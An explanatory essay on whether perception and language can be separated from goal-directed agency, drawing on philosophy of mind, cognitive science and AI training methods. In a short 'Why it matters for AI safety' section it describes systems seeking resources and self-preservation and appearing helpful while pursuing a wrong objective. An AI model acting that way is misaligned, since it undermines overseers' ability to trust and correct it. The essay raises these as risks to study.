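# Can perception and language competence be separated from goal-directed agency?

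## What it would mean to separate perception and language from goals

In a healthy human adult, seeing, speaking and wanting occur together. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether a system could perceive its surroundings in detail and use language well while wanting nothing and pursuing no goal. The question concerns animals and people as much as machines, though machines provide the clearest examples.

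A thermostat has something like a goal but almost no perception. It switches a heater on when the room is colder than its setting and off when the room is warmer, and it registers only the temperature. An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and outputs a label, such as "dog" or "bicycle". A good one recognises hundreds of kinds of object in bad light and from odd angles, but it pursues no goal. It does not try again if the label is wrong, and it runs the same way whether or not anyone reads the label.

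In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy ascribed only three beliefs to a thermostat (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no beliefs about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs. He admitted that this was partly a provocation, but he seriously proposed ascribing mental qualities to machines one at a time, because a machine may have some and lack others. He also thought that a Martian or a machine would need an intellect much like the human one, since similar problems require similar structures, whereas human motivation seemed to him full of accidents that nobody would want to program in. He did not conclude from this that intelligence needs no goals at all, and the reasoning program he hoped to see would still do whatever it concluded would advance its goals.

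### Perceiving, wanting and acting

Perception means using sensory input to form states that represent features of the surroundings, such as an object's shape, distance or identity. The classifier does this, but the thermostat barely does. Language competence is the ability to produce and interpret well-formed, meaningful language, regardless of what it is used for. Someone who understands every word of a ransom note shares this competence with the kidnapper without sharing the kidnapper's purpose.

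A goal-directed system selects its outputs because of their expected outcomes, and adjusts them when circumstances change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock cuts the flow of water, but it would be no different if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit, however, would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way.

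In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left 30 percent. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, the odds reverse. A mouse that has had the chance to learn of the change will go left, and this switch is the evidence that it was going right to get the cheese.

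The thermostat fails the test because, if its heater were replaced with a cooling unit, it would still switch the unit on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known of the swap, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* passes. Kenton and colleagues conclude more generally that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This makes it hard to decide whether the system should include the process that created it, a problem that also arises with trained AI.

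Some researchers doubt that there is an objective fact about whether a system has goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, either from a model's behaviour or from its internal states. The boundary problem gives this view some support, since whether a thermostat counts as goal-directed depends on what the observer includes as part of it. But once the observer has fixed the boundary, experiments can test whether the system's behaviour changes with its consequences. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its capabilities toward a goal it has been given. It estimates those capabilities from subtasks, then measures how fully the model uses them on the whole task. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. A model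 can evidently have more competence than it uses, but that is very different from having no goals.

Agency is goal-directedness together with the means to act on the world, and it comes in degrees. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes the lack of consensus on a definition and adopts Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, which describes agents as systems that can perform increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed actions, across several domains, with limited external control. In *The Scientist AI*, a design proposal from the research organisation LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base agency on three things: goal-directedness, intelligence, and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Affordances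 alone do not make an agent, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) holds that having more of them does not by itself make a system more agentic. Including intelligence in the definition is reasonable for judging risk, but it is safer to leave it out when asking whether intelligence can exist without agency.

The last term, motivational architecture, means the parts of a system that assign value to outcomes and drive behaviour toward them, such as needs, rewards or preferences. In the thermostat these are a dial and a switch. Theories of desire differ on what it takes for such parts to amount to *wanting*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. On this theory, a system with no dispositions to act wants nothing. The philosopher Timothy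 Schroeder holds instead that a creature desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning, which it could do even if it could neither move nor feel. On his theory, a machine that only prints text might have desires, depending on how it learns. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to desire something is for it to *appear good*, which makes desire a high-level kind of perception. If they are right, wanting requires perceiving, but a system could still perceive without wanting.

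### Direction of fit

Philosophers commonly distinguish representing the world from wanting it to be some way by saying that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit. A belief, like a statement, is at fault if it does not match the world, whereas a desire, like a command, is satisfied when the world comes to match it.

The best-known illustration is Elizabeth Anscombe's, from 1957. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the shopping list, the mistake is in what the man did, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. The list and the record might contain the same words, so only their roles distinguish them. The classifier's label has the role of the detective's record, and the thermostat's setting has the role of the shopping list. The question of whether perception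 and language can do without goals is therefore whether a rich mind could consist entirely of states that have the same role as the detective's record.

Michael Smith tried to use direction of fit as a test for sorting a system's internal states into beliefs and desires. Roughly, a belief that the road is dry tends to disappear when the believer has a perception of a wet road, whereas a desire for a dry road tends to survive that perception and dispose the person to do something about it. Sobel and Copp (2001) object in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* that an experienced driver who sees shimmering "puddles" on hot tarmac has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Smith could reply that the driver must accept the perception as accurate, but accepting it as accurate is itself a belief, so the account would use belief to explain belief. The test also has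 trouble with desires, because a fair-weather fan really does want the team to win but stops wanting it once the team starts losing.

These objections weaken the test more than the distinction. A shopping list and a detective's record clearly differ, but the objections show that we can't expect to identify the difference from a single causal pattern. That is a problem for anyone who wants to certify that a machine has no desires. Philosophers also disagree about whether there are "besires", states with both directions of fit at once. If perception consisted largely of besires, a mind containing only pure records could not perceive.

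### Two ways of training a machine

A language model is a program that works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next one, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps. For three tokens:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

During training, the model compares each prediction with the token that actually came next in a human text. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. After each batch of text, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the penalty, and it repeats this across an enormous body of writing. The learning is passive, meaning that the model neither chooses nor causes the data, and its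 predictions don't change the text. The result is called a base model. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Asked for the capital of France, a base model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are a common kind of text.

Reinforcement learning trains a system using scores rather than correct answers. Lambert's example is a thermostat that learns by trial and error. It begins by flipping the heater on and off at random, and it earns one point at each step when the room is within two degrees of 70°F. Training gradually makes the choices that earned points more likely. It maximises the expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The learner's own actions determine which temperatures it encounters next, and their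 consequences provide the training signal. With language models, the setup is usually simpler. The action is a whole response to a prompt, a second model trained on human preferences scores it (or a program checks a mathematical answer), and the response typically has no influence on which prompt comes next. In DeepSeek R1, an influential reasoning model, reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for the prediction stage, or about 5 percent of the total. Lambert reports that the share has since been growing in frontier models.

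A trained system need not pursue what its training procedure optimises, so we cannot conclude that a system lacks goals because it was trained on prediction, or has them because it was trained by reinforcement learning. Kenton and colleagues test for agency by asking whether a system would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Behaviour learned through reinforcement learning is frozen once training ends and generally would not adapt, so by their test the agent is the training process.

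### Four questions in one

The claim that a competence "can be separated from goals" has at least four meanings, and a base language model illustrates how much they differ.

Fornasiere and colleagues think a base model's competence, once learned, can operate without goals. By their standard, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. An image classifier trained in the ordinary way has no such preference, but one whose designers gave double weight to a single class does. A model that has learned the distribution of human text also lacks such a preference, at least relative to the text it learned from. Jerry Fodor made a comparable claim about human perception and language in his theory of mental modules.

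A skill that can be used without motivation might still have needed a motivated learner to acquire it. A retired sailor, for example, may read the sky idly after forty years of having to. The base model had no rewards and took no actions during training, but everything it learned from was written by people with purposes, such as persuading, entertaining or coordinating with each other. As with the thermostat, whether it learned without goals depends on where one draws the boundary, around the learner alone or around the learner and its teachers.

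Even if a system with no goals produces excellent text, one can still deny that its internal states count as perception or understanding. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) describes the objection that an AI system's outputs may not reflect stable internal states that function as beliefs, and sides with those who treat the matter as largely empirical. It cannot be wholly empirical, because someone who thinks that beliefs by nature guide action toward what one wants will not change their mind on seeing stable internal states. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), a reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, McCarthy wrote that he was "not entirely convinced that the attribution of beliefs always requires the attribution of goals", and guessed that much more partial structures were reasonable.

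The base model does badly on the test of whether a system is free of goals and stays that way in use. Fornasiere and colleagues count it as free of goals when it only predicts, but add that developers can easily give it some through reinforcement learning, further training on instructions, or just the software they wrap around it. The last of these needs no retraining. If the context sets up a goal and the model writes what a person would write next, it will often behave like an agent, because the people it imitates are agents.

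Much of the disagreement in this area comes from people using evidence about one of these questions to answer another. For example, showing that a base model has no preferences of its own gives no reassurance about what a product built on it will do.

### Why it matters for AI safety

If understanding can be separated from wanting, engineers could build very capable systems that want nothing, and several of the standard worries about advanced AI would not apply to them, because those worries are mostly about goals. Kenton and colleagues list two: goal-directed behaviour can turn pathological in conditions the designers did not anticipate, and systems with quite different goals may all seek resources and their own preservation, since both are useful for almost anything. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that as a system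 grows more capable, good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of its objectives, because a system with the wrong objective may be helpful for as long as helpfulness serves that objective. A system with no objective would have no such reason to appear helpful.

LawZero's proposal depends on the separation being possible, and on understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope" needing no preferences about how the world goes. The older case for building AI as a tool rather than an agent depends on the same assumption. If that assumption is wrong, and high competence brings goals with it, developers will have to get those goals right or keep control of systems whose goals they got wrong. Even a system with no goals of its own would serve the goals of whoever was asking it questions. Fornasiere and colleagues accept this, and say that access to their system would need restriction and regulation.

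## The modular view: perception and language as self-contained systems

LawZero's assumption that a system can understand without wanting has an older counterpart in the study of the human mind. Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, defended a form of faculty psychology, the old idea that the mind consists of several quite different mechanisms whose interaction produces behaviour. His version implies that human perception and language work without using information about what the person wants.

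In Fodor's model, the mind works in stages. Sense organs convert light and sound into signals. Input systems turn these signals into representations of the surroundings, which central systems use to form beliefs and plan actions. Desires play a role only at the central stage. Fodor counted language among the input systems, alongside vision and hearing. On his account, a listener recognizes a sentence from sound waves in much the same way as a viewer recognizes a chair from patterns of light.

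### What makes a system a module

Fodor listed nine features of modules without defining the term, and counted a system as modular if it was modular "to some interesting extent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), in its 2025 revision, explains each feature. A module handles a narrow range of inputs, such as faces, colours or sentences. It is also fast. People who repeat speech aloud while listening to it lag by only about a quarter of a second, roughly one syllable. Its outputs are "shallow", which seems to mean that vision might produce DOG or CHAIR but never PROTON. The rest of the mind receives the output without the intermediate steps, so a listener is aware of what a sentence means but not of the analysis that produced the meaning. A module has its own brain circuitry, and damage can disable it while sparing the rest (some patients can't recognise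 faces, others can't see motion). It also develops on a largely inborn schedule, as when children everywhere start using single words at around 12 months and complex grammar at around 24.

The remaining two features, mandatory operation and encapsulation, matter most here. A mandatory system runs whenever its input arrives, whether or not the person wants it to. English speakers, for example, can't hear English as mere noise even if they try. An encapsulated system uses only its input and its own store of information. The part of the mind that parses sentences, for instance, uses only the sound of the utterance and the grammar of the language. It can determine that the speaker intended a question, but it can't use what the listener knows about the speaker to do so.

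Fodor's evidence for encapsulation came largely from illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines are equal in length, but the one with inward-pointing arrowheads at its ends looks longer than the one with outward-pointing arrowheads. Viewers who measure the lines learn that they are equal, but this knowledge doesn't change how the lines look.

The illusion shows that a belief can fail to change what we see. Modules are also supposed to be unaffected by desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes their mandatory operation to insensitivity to the organism's "utilities", meaning how much it values different outcomes. Zenon Pylyshyn calls a perceptual system "cognitively impenetrable" if beliefs and desires cannot directly change its workings in a way that makes sense given their content. It would count as penetration if wanting the lines to look equal made them look equal, but not if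 being upset about them blurred one's vision with tears.

A system can be impenetrable without being encapsulated. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a video of someone saying "ga" while hearing a recording of "ba" report hearing "da". Hearing speech apparently draws on sight, but no wish or opinion is involved. Impenetrability is therefore the relevant property for the question of goals. In 1999, Pylyshyn claimed impenetrability only for early vision, the first stages of visual processing, and avoided the word "modular" because he thought it conflated several ideas.

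### One percept for any purpose

If perception works like this, a hill looks the same whether the viewer wants to climb it, wants to paint it or has no plans at all. One argument for building a mind this way is a comparison with a free press, which Firestone and Scholl attribute to their colleague Alan Gilchrist in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016). A government might gain in the short run by distorting the news, but it can't foresee everything that people will need the news for. Likewise, a hiker who sees a hill mainly as something to climb may later need it as a landmark or as a refuge from a flood. If tiredness made the hill look higher, the hiker might overestimate how safe it would be in a flood.

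This is a good argument for keeping desires out of perception, but it applies to creatures that have many desires. It gives no reason to expect perception in a creature that has none. Encapsulation also doesn't explain how a module came to exist. The human visual system may work without input from hunger and still have evolved because our ancestors had to find food.

### Knowing a language and using it

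The linguist Noam Chomsky separated language from its uses in a different way. As Fodor explains, Chomsky's "language organ" is primarily a body of knowledge. People who know English can tell that "they are flying planes" has two readings, because both follow from the grammar they have learned. But knowledge doesn't produce behaviour on its own. Someone who answers "19" when asked for 7 + 12 needs to know arithmetic and also needs some mechanism for putting that knowledge into action. Chomsky called the knowledge "competence" and its use "performance".

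Competence in this sense is free of goals almost by definition, since a grammar can entail that a sentence has two readings but not whether to say it. But competence does nothing by itself. Fodor points out that even working out silently what follows from one's knowledge takes a mechanism. Memory limits, for example, are explained by mechanisms rather than beliefs. Nobody supposes that people can repeat only about seven unrelated items from a list because they believe they ought to forget the rest. So a claim that a working language system can run without goals has to be about mechanisms, and Chomsky's distinction is not enough to establish it. Brain damage gives some support to Fodor's stronger claim, since it can take away complex syntax from people who are otherwise cognitively normal.

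### The weather watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, and a conception of an objective world in space. But they are "constitutionally incapable of any sort of behavior", and are not even disposed to behave (quoted on the blog Atheist Ethicist, 2018). This thought experiment seems at first to show directly that minds don't need goals.

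Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, takes Strawson's story to be mainly an argument against the idea that wanting something is being disposed to act, and thinks the argument succeeds. A defender of that idea could reply that watchers who want rain would make it rain if they could, and so are disposed to act after all. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, objects that if triggering conditions can be this broad, anyone with a desire automatically counts as disposed to act on it. He also notes that by "action" Strawson means overt public behaviour, which leaves open whether the watchers might do things privately, such as turning their attention from the clouds to the wind.

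If the story works, it separates having a mind from being able to act, but it doesn't separate perception from motivation. The watchers want things, and their interest in the weather is their defining trait. To separate perception from motivation, the story would need a second population that saw the same skies and didn't care. Someone who thinks desires are dispositions to act could reply that the watchers are already that population, since they can't act and therefore want nothing, but this contradicts Strawson's description of them. And even if we can imagine indifferent watchers, it doesn't follow that any brain or machine could work that way.

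### Does wanting something change how it looks?

Evidence that desires alter what people see would count against the modular view, and psychologists have reported such effects since the 1940s. In 1947 Jerome Bruner and Cecile Goodman found that children judged coins to be larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that poor children exaggerated more than rich ones. Later researchers could reproduce the effect only when people judged from memory, and interest faded. Interest returned in the 1990s, and by 2016 Firestone and Scholl had counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported effects of thoughts, wishes or moods on perception.

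One of the best known is *Wishful Seeing* (2010), in which Emily Balcetis and David Dunning report five experiments on distance. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Close Encounters of the Desired Kind*, half the volunteers in one experiment drank water and the other half ate salty pretzels, then all of them estimated the distance to a bottle of water. The thirsty half judged it to be closer. In another experiment, people threw a beanbag at a gift card on the floor, and the closest throw won the card. Scientific American reports that, on average, throws at a $25 card fell nine inches short, while throws at a worthless card went an inch too far. Balcetis and Dunning concluded that people see desirable things as nearer than they are, and so underthrow.

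Even if these experiments show that thirst biases the perception of distance, they don't show that perceiving distance depends on thirst or any other desire. The people who had drunk their fill could still see the bottle. The experiments challenge Fodor's claim that desire doesn't affect human perception, which is a stronger claim than that perception can exist without desire.

### Six pitfalls

Firestone and Scholl argue that none of the reported effects is convincing, and that six mistakes account for most of them. One mistake is to test only whether an effect appears where a theory predicts it, and never whether it disappears where the theory says it should. Their test for disappearance is based on a known mistake in art history, the "El Greco fallacy". Art historians once suggested that El Greco painted elongated figures because astigmatism, a defect of the eye, made the world look stretched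 to him. But the canvas would have looked stretched too, so he would have had to paint a figure in its true proportions to make it match what he saw.

The same reasoning applies to an earlier finding that people who had been thinking about their own unethical acts rated the room as darker on a numerical scale. Firestone and Scholl repeated the study with a scale of grey patches instead of numbers. If guilt made everything look 10 percent darker, the patches would look darker along with the room, and the same patch would still match it. A real effect on vision should therefore have disappeared in this version. People still picked a darker patch, so guilt must have changed something other than how the room looked.

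They ran a similar test on the finding that doorways look narrower to people holding a wide rod. Subjects matched the width of one opening to that of another, and the effect again appeared where it should have cancelled out. Critics replied that people expect to walk through only the first opening, so only that one should look narrower. But the instructions had asked subjects to imagine walking through both. The El Greco test is elegant, but it applies only where the supposed distortion would affect the measuring device as much as the thing measured, and it isn't clear that a beanbag throw meets that condition.

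Firestone and Scholl illustrate the other pitfalls with studies of their own and of others:

- People may report a judgement instead of what they see. Those who threw a heavy ball at a target estimated that it was farther away than those who threw a light one. In a follow-up, the difference appeared when the instructions asked how far away people *felt* the target was, taking non-visual factors into account, and disappeared when they asked how far away it looked.
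- People may guess what the experimenter expects. Wearing a heavy backpack raises estimates of a hill's steepness, but not when the experimenter says that the pack holds monitoring equipment. More than 75 percent of people who got a backpack without explanation guessed that it was meant to alter their estimates.
- The pictures may differ in ways that have nothing to do with their meaning. A photograph of a Black face looks darker than one of a White face with the same average luminance. When Firestone and Scholl blurred the faces so much that most observers thought they were of the same race, the difference remained.
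- A word may be easier to recognise because of memory. People identify briefly flashed moral words, such as "illegal", more accurately than unrelated words. The advantage was 3.9 percent for moral words, but 4.3 percent for words about transport and 8.6 percent for words about clothing. Related words bring each other to mind, whatever they are about.

The remaining pitfall is attention, which turned out to be the most contentious.

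Firestone and Scholl suspect that strategy explains the beanbag result. Someone who wants the $25 card may aim short to allow for the bounce, but wouldn't bother for a worthless one. In a follow-up by Frank Durgin and colleagues, people threw farther when told to hit the card than when told to land closest to it. In a commentary published with Firestone and Scholl's article, Balcetis and Shana Cole object that Durgin's team never compared valuable cards with worthless ones, and so showed only that strategy *could* matter. They also cite a version in which people threw at a frame that held either a $100 bill or nothing, and no prize depended on the throw. Firestone and Scholl reply that seeing money they might win later also made people feel more energised, which could itself affect a throw. Balcetis and Cole are right that Durgin's study didn't settle the cause, but while such explanations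 remain open, a nine-inch difference in throws is weak evidence about what anyone saw.

### The dispute over attention

The journal printed 34 commentaries, many of them hostile. In *Perception, As You Make It*, Vinson, Abney and colleagues argue that people can choose whether to see a duck or a rabbit in the famous ambiguous drawing. They also describe sine-wave speech, a stripped-down recording that sounds like squeaking wheels until listeners are told that it is speech, and sometimes what the words are. They then hear words and can't fully go back to hearing squeaks. Finally, they point out that the primary visual cortex, where most visual signals first reach the cortex, receives connections back from many other regions, including the amygdala, which is involved in emotion.

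Sine-wave speech is the best of these examples, but it shows information changing what people hear. Desire has little to do with it, since listeners who want to hear the squeaks again can't. On the anatomy, Firestone and Scholl reply that a theory in which everything in the brain influences everything else can't explain why some still pictures seem to move even when the viewer knows they aren't moving. They also endorse Moshe Gur's argument that the returning connections are too coarse to alter fine visual detail, since they pass through cells that each cover an area at least the size of a palm held at arm's length. That would rule out changes to how a freckle looks, but it is less clear that it would rule out changes to how bright a whole room looks.

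Firestone and Scholl explain the duck-rabbit by attention. Studies of ambiguous figures found that people switch between readings by attending to different parts of the drawing, which Firestone and Scholl compare to moving one's eyes. Shifting attention changes the input to vision but not how vision processes it. The effect is the same whatever the reason for attending, even if a sudden event captures the person's attention against their will.

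Diane Beck and John Clevenger think the comparison with turning off the lights fails. When people search film clips for either humans or vehicles, cells across much of the visual cortex change what they respond to, shifting toward whatever the person is looking for. Beck and Clevenger argue that the observer's goal has therefore altered the visual machinery itself. Firestone and Scholl answer that attending to a feature is more like looking through a tinted lens, and that attention is part of perception anyway. The second answer comes close to making their position true by definition. If attention is part of perception and goals direct attention, then goals do affect perception, at least in people who have them.

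*Motivation biases behavior but not perception* reports four experiments designed to separate these routes. The researchers varied how much people valued something and how well it fitted their personal goals. They controlled for where people looked and attended, and distinguished changes in perception from a readiness to give one answer over another. Value biased people's answers and where they looked. Where they looked explained the differences in how well they saw and in which interpretation of an ambiguous image they reported. This favours Firestone and Scholl's view that motivation affects where people look but not how vision processes what they look at.

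The modular view also allows desires to influence perception by directing where we look. People often look where their goals direct them, but bright flashes and sudden movements attract attention without a goal, and an ordinary image classifier processes the whole photograph.

### Where modularity stands now

Later evidence has counted against some of Fodor's nine features. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that most sizeable regions of the cortex take part in several different tasks. For example, the area once thought to be dedicated to faces also responds to cars and birds. The senses also influence each other more than strict encapsulation allows. People who see one flash accompanied by two beeps often report two flashes. Listeners use context to identify words, too. When a cough replaces the first sound of "*eel", they hear "wheel" in "the *eel is on the axle" and "peel" in "the *eel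 is on the orange". Even the Müller-Lyer illusion varies between cultures, and some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari are nearly immune to it. That suggests that years of childhood experience shape vision, but not that adults can correct the illusion by knowing the lines are equal.

These findings concern information and experience, and none shows that desires are part of perception. The encyclopedia calls the possibility that beliefs and desires penetrate vision arguably the most serious challenge to modularity, but concludes that the case for it is weaker than its proponents claim. Some philosophers now defend looser versions of modularity, such as E. J. Green's, which allows thought to influence perception within strict limits. Others, including Andy Clark, reject the division between perception and thought altogether, because they think the brain perceives by predicting its input from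 everything it knows. Ned Block keeps the division but thinks it is mainly a difference in format, with perception representing things more like a picture and thought more like a sentence.

Fodor also held that central systems are *not* modular, and the encyclopedia describes his argument for this as hard to resist. Deciding what to believe can draw on anything a person knows, as when a fact about botany matters in astronomy, and it depends on how well a hypothesis fits with everything else they believe. An encapsulated system couldn't do this. So modularity covers seeing a chair and parsing a sentence, but not working out whether the sentence is true or what would follow if it were. Fodor assigned that work to the central systems, which also do the planning. He gave no reason to think that forming beliefs requires desires, but if the two are separable, encapsulation can't be the reason.

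## The action-oriented view: perceiving and speaking as things an agent does

On Fodor's account, perception ends with a description of the scene, which the rest of the mind may use or ignore. The philosopher Susan Hurley called this kind of account the "input-output picture", on which perception is input from the world to the mind, action is output from the mind to the world, and thought comes between them. If the picture is right, a creature could in principle have the input without the output. A rival tradition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015) traces to George Berkeley in 1709, holds that perception and action are too closely tied for a creature to have perception without action.

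Claims in this tradition vary widely in strength. The neuroscientists Paul Cisek and John Kalaska defend the weakest, that perception *evolved for* action. A stronger claim is that action *shapes* perception, because the brain uses its own movement commands to work out what is around it. Hermann von Helmholtz held a version of this in the nineteenth century. The strongest claim, from the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë, is that perceiving *consists in* a mastery of action, so a creature with no bodily skills could not perceive.

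Helmholtz's evidence came partly from people who couldn't move their eyes. When they tried to look to one side, the whole scene seemed to jump in that direction. The usual explanation is that the brain keeps a copy of each command to the eyes and uses it to cancel the resulting image shift. If the eye turns 10 degrees to the right, the command counts as +10 and the image shift as −10, so they sum to zero and the world seems to stay still. The cancellation can't be that exact, since when experimenters move the scene during an eye movement, people fail to notice shifts of up to 30 percent of the movement's size. Some researchers now think the brain mainly checks whether a few landmarks are where it expected them. A camera bolted to a wall doesn't have this problem, so the finding applies to perceivers that move.

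### Affordances

The psychologist James Gibson, who inspired much of the modern work, defined affordances as the opportunities for action that an environment offers an animal. In *Distal Engagement*, Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin give the examples of a mug, which affords grasping to animals with opposable thumbs, and a step, which looks climbable or not depending on its height and the perceiver's leg length. Gibson thought that animals perceive affordances directly, by detecting patterns in the light, without first building an internal model of the scene. Many of these patterns exist only for an animal that moves. A small cup nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the eye, but when the viewer's head moves, the nearer cup's image shifts faster.

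A pen affords writing, stirring coffee, marking a page and much else, and nobody perceives all these uses at once. If people did, they would need a further mechanism to choose among them, which Gibson's followers want to avoid. Brancazio and Segundo-Ortin therefore argue that the perceiver's goals guide the search for affordances, and they quote Gibson saying something similar. That would give goals a role inside perception, but their argument covers only how a busy animal narrows down what it perceives. The affordances themselves depend on what the perceiver's body can do, not on what the perceiver wants. A step is still climbable for someone who has no reason to go upstairs, and that person can see that it is.

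### Preparing several actions at once

Cisek and Kalaska (2010), in *Neural Mechanisms for Interacting with a World Full of Action Choices*, propose that an animal prepares several movements in parallel while it gathers information for choosing between them. A monkey reaching for fruit, for example, may also need to be ready to run. In the textbook account, the animal perceives the scene, decides what to do and then prepares one movement. On their "affordance competition hypothesis", the dorsal stream, a pathway from the visual cortex to the parietal lobe, works out the direction and other details of each possible movement. The ventral stream, which runs along the temporal lobe, identifies objects. Object identity, together with information from other regions about payoffs, biases the competition until one movement is selected.

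Recordings from monkeys fit the proposal. When a monkey sees a target but doesn't yet know whether to look at it or reach for it, cells start firing both in an area that controls the eyes and in one that controls the arm. Once the monkey is told which to do, one area becomes more active than the other. If a cue leaves the direction of a reach unclear, activity in the motor areas covers all the possible directions and narrows when better information arrives. *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* reports that people started reaching later when choosing between two targets than when there was only one, but were better at stopping. Both results would make sense if competing plans weaken each other.

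The monkeys in such experiments report their decisions by moving, so it is unsurprising that traces of the decisions appear in the circuits for movement. Cisek and Kalaska restrict their hypothesis accordingly, and accept that people probably answer an email largely in the textbook order, by reading, thinking and then typing. Their model also keeps information about what is in the environment partly distinct from information about what it is worth. Payoffs influence which movement is selected, while the dorsal stream works out how to make each one. The two kinds of information mix, because the regions are connected in both directions and the influence of payoffs spreads across much of the cortex.

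### Signals that describe and direct at once

Some simple animals hardly seem to have a description of the world apart from their response to it. Noë (2006), in *Précis of Action in Perception*, mentions a water beetle that swims toward light because light directly alters its swimming. This normally takes it up to the air it needs, but if the light is at the bottom, it swims down and dies.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan described the states of such animals in "Pushmi-Pullyu Representations" (1995), named after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. Her examples include a hen's food call, which both signals to the chicks that there is food here and directs them to come and eat. The call has the direction of fit of both a detective's record and a shopping list, since it is wrong if there is no food and fails if the chicks don't come. The chicks don't need to infer that they should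 move from a belief about food and a desire for it. Millikan thought perceiving affordances could work the same way, with a single inner state that both represents the layout of the scene and guides movement through it.

Purely descriptive states require more machinery. An animal that stores the bare fact that there is food by the river must store its goals separately, and it can use the fact only by combining it with a goal, such as eating when it is hungry. Millikan therefore regarded pure description and pure direction as more sophisticated than states that do both, and so as later achievements.

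This account supports separability in advanced minds. Storing facts separately from goals lets an animal use them for goals it doesn't yet have, so a stored fact can't have a particular goal built into it. A person can know where the river is for years and never go there. But the account also implies that this ability depended on goals to evolve. Storing facts takes energy, and natural selection would hardly have preserved the ability in an animal that had no goals to use them for. Millikan's wider theory makes the dependence stronger, because a state gets its meaning from what such states did for the creature's ancestors. Even then, a state can have meaning without a present desire, though not without a history of useful behaviour.

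### Seeing as knowing how things would change

In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) call the rules by which sensory input changes with movement *sensorimotor contingencies*. When the eyes turn, the image shifts and distorts on the retina, and when they blink, it goes blank. Neither movement affects hearing, but turning the head changes how much sooner a sound reaches one ear than the other. O'Regan and Noë think these different rules distinguish seeing from hearing. On their view, seeing is a way of exploring the world that draws on a practical grasp of the visual rules.

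A round dinner plate illustrates this for shape. Its outline is a circle from directly above and flattens into an ellipse as the viewer's eyes drop toward table level. When the line of sight is at 30 degrees to the tabletop, the plate looks about half as tall as it is wide. An oval platter can have the same outline from one position, but its outline changes as the viewer walks round the table, while the plate's stays the same. According to O'Regan and Noë, the visual quality of a shape is the set of all the distortions it would undergo as it or the viewer moved. They say the brain condenses these distortions into a few laws. On their view, someone can see that the plate is round without moving, but must implicitly know how moving would change its outline.

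In their example of such a law, a long straight line keeps stimulating the same receptors as the eye moves along it. This would be true even if someone had scrambled the optic nerve, so the brain could recognise straightness whatever code it used.

Noë's main evidence comes from people who wore prism spectacles. One of them, in an experiment by Ivo Kohler published in 1951, saw walls slant, roads arch and a truck start to bend. The light reaching his eyes was sharp and carried all the normal information, but his movements no longer changed it in the way he was used to. Once he had adapted, taking the spectacles off caused the same distortions. Noë concludes that people who lose their grasp of how movement changes what they see have a kind of blindness. He also cites an experiment in which kittens that rode passively on a carousel failed to develop normal depth perception. His other example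 is a device that turns a camera's images into vibrations on the skin. Blind people who used it came to perceive objects out in front of them, but in early experiments only if they controlled the camera themselves.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives other explanations for these results. People also adapt to prisms when they are moved by an experimenter, and some adapt without moving at all if the mismatch between where a hand looks to be and where it feels to be is obvious enough. Blind people who don't know how the camera is moving may be unable to work out what the vibrations mean. In both cases, moving oneself may matter because it is a good source of information.

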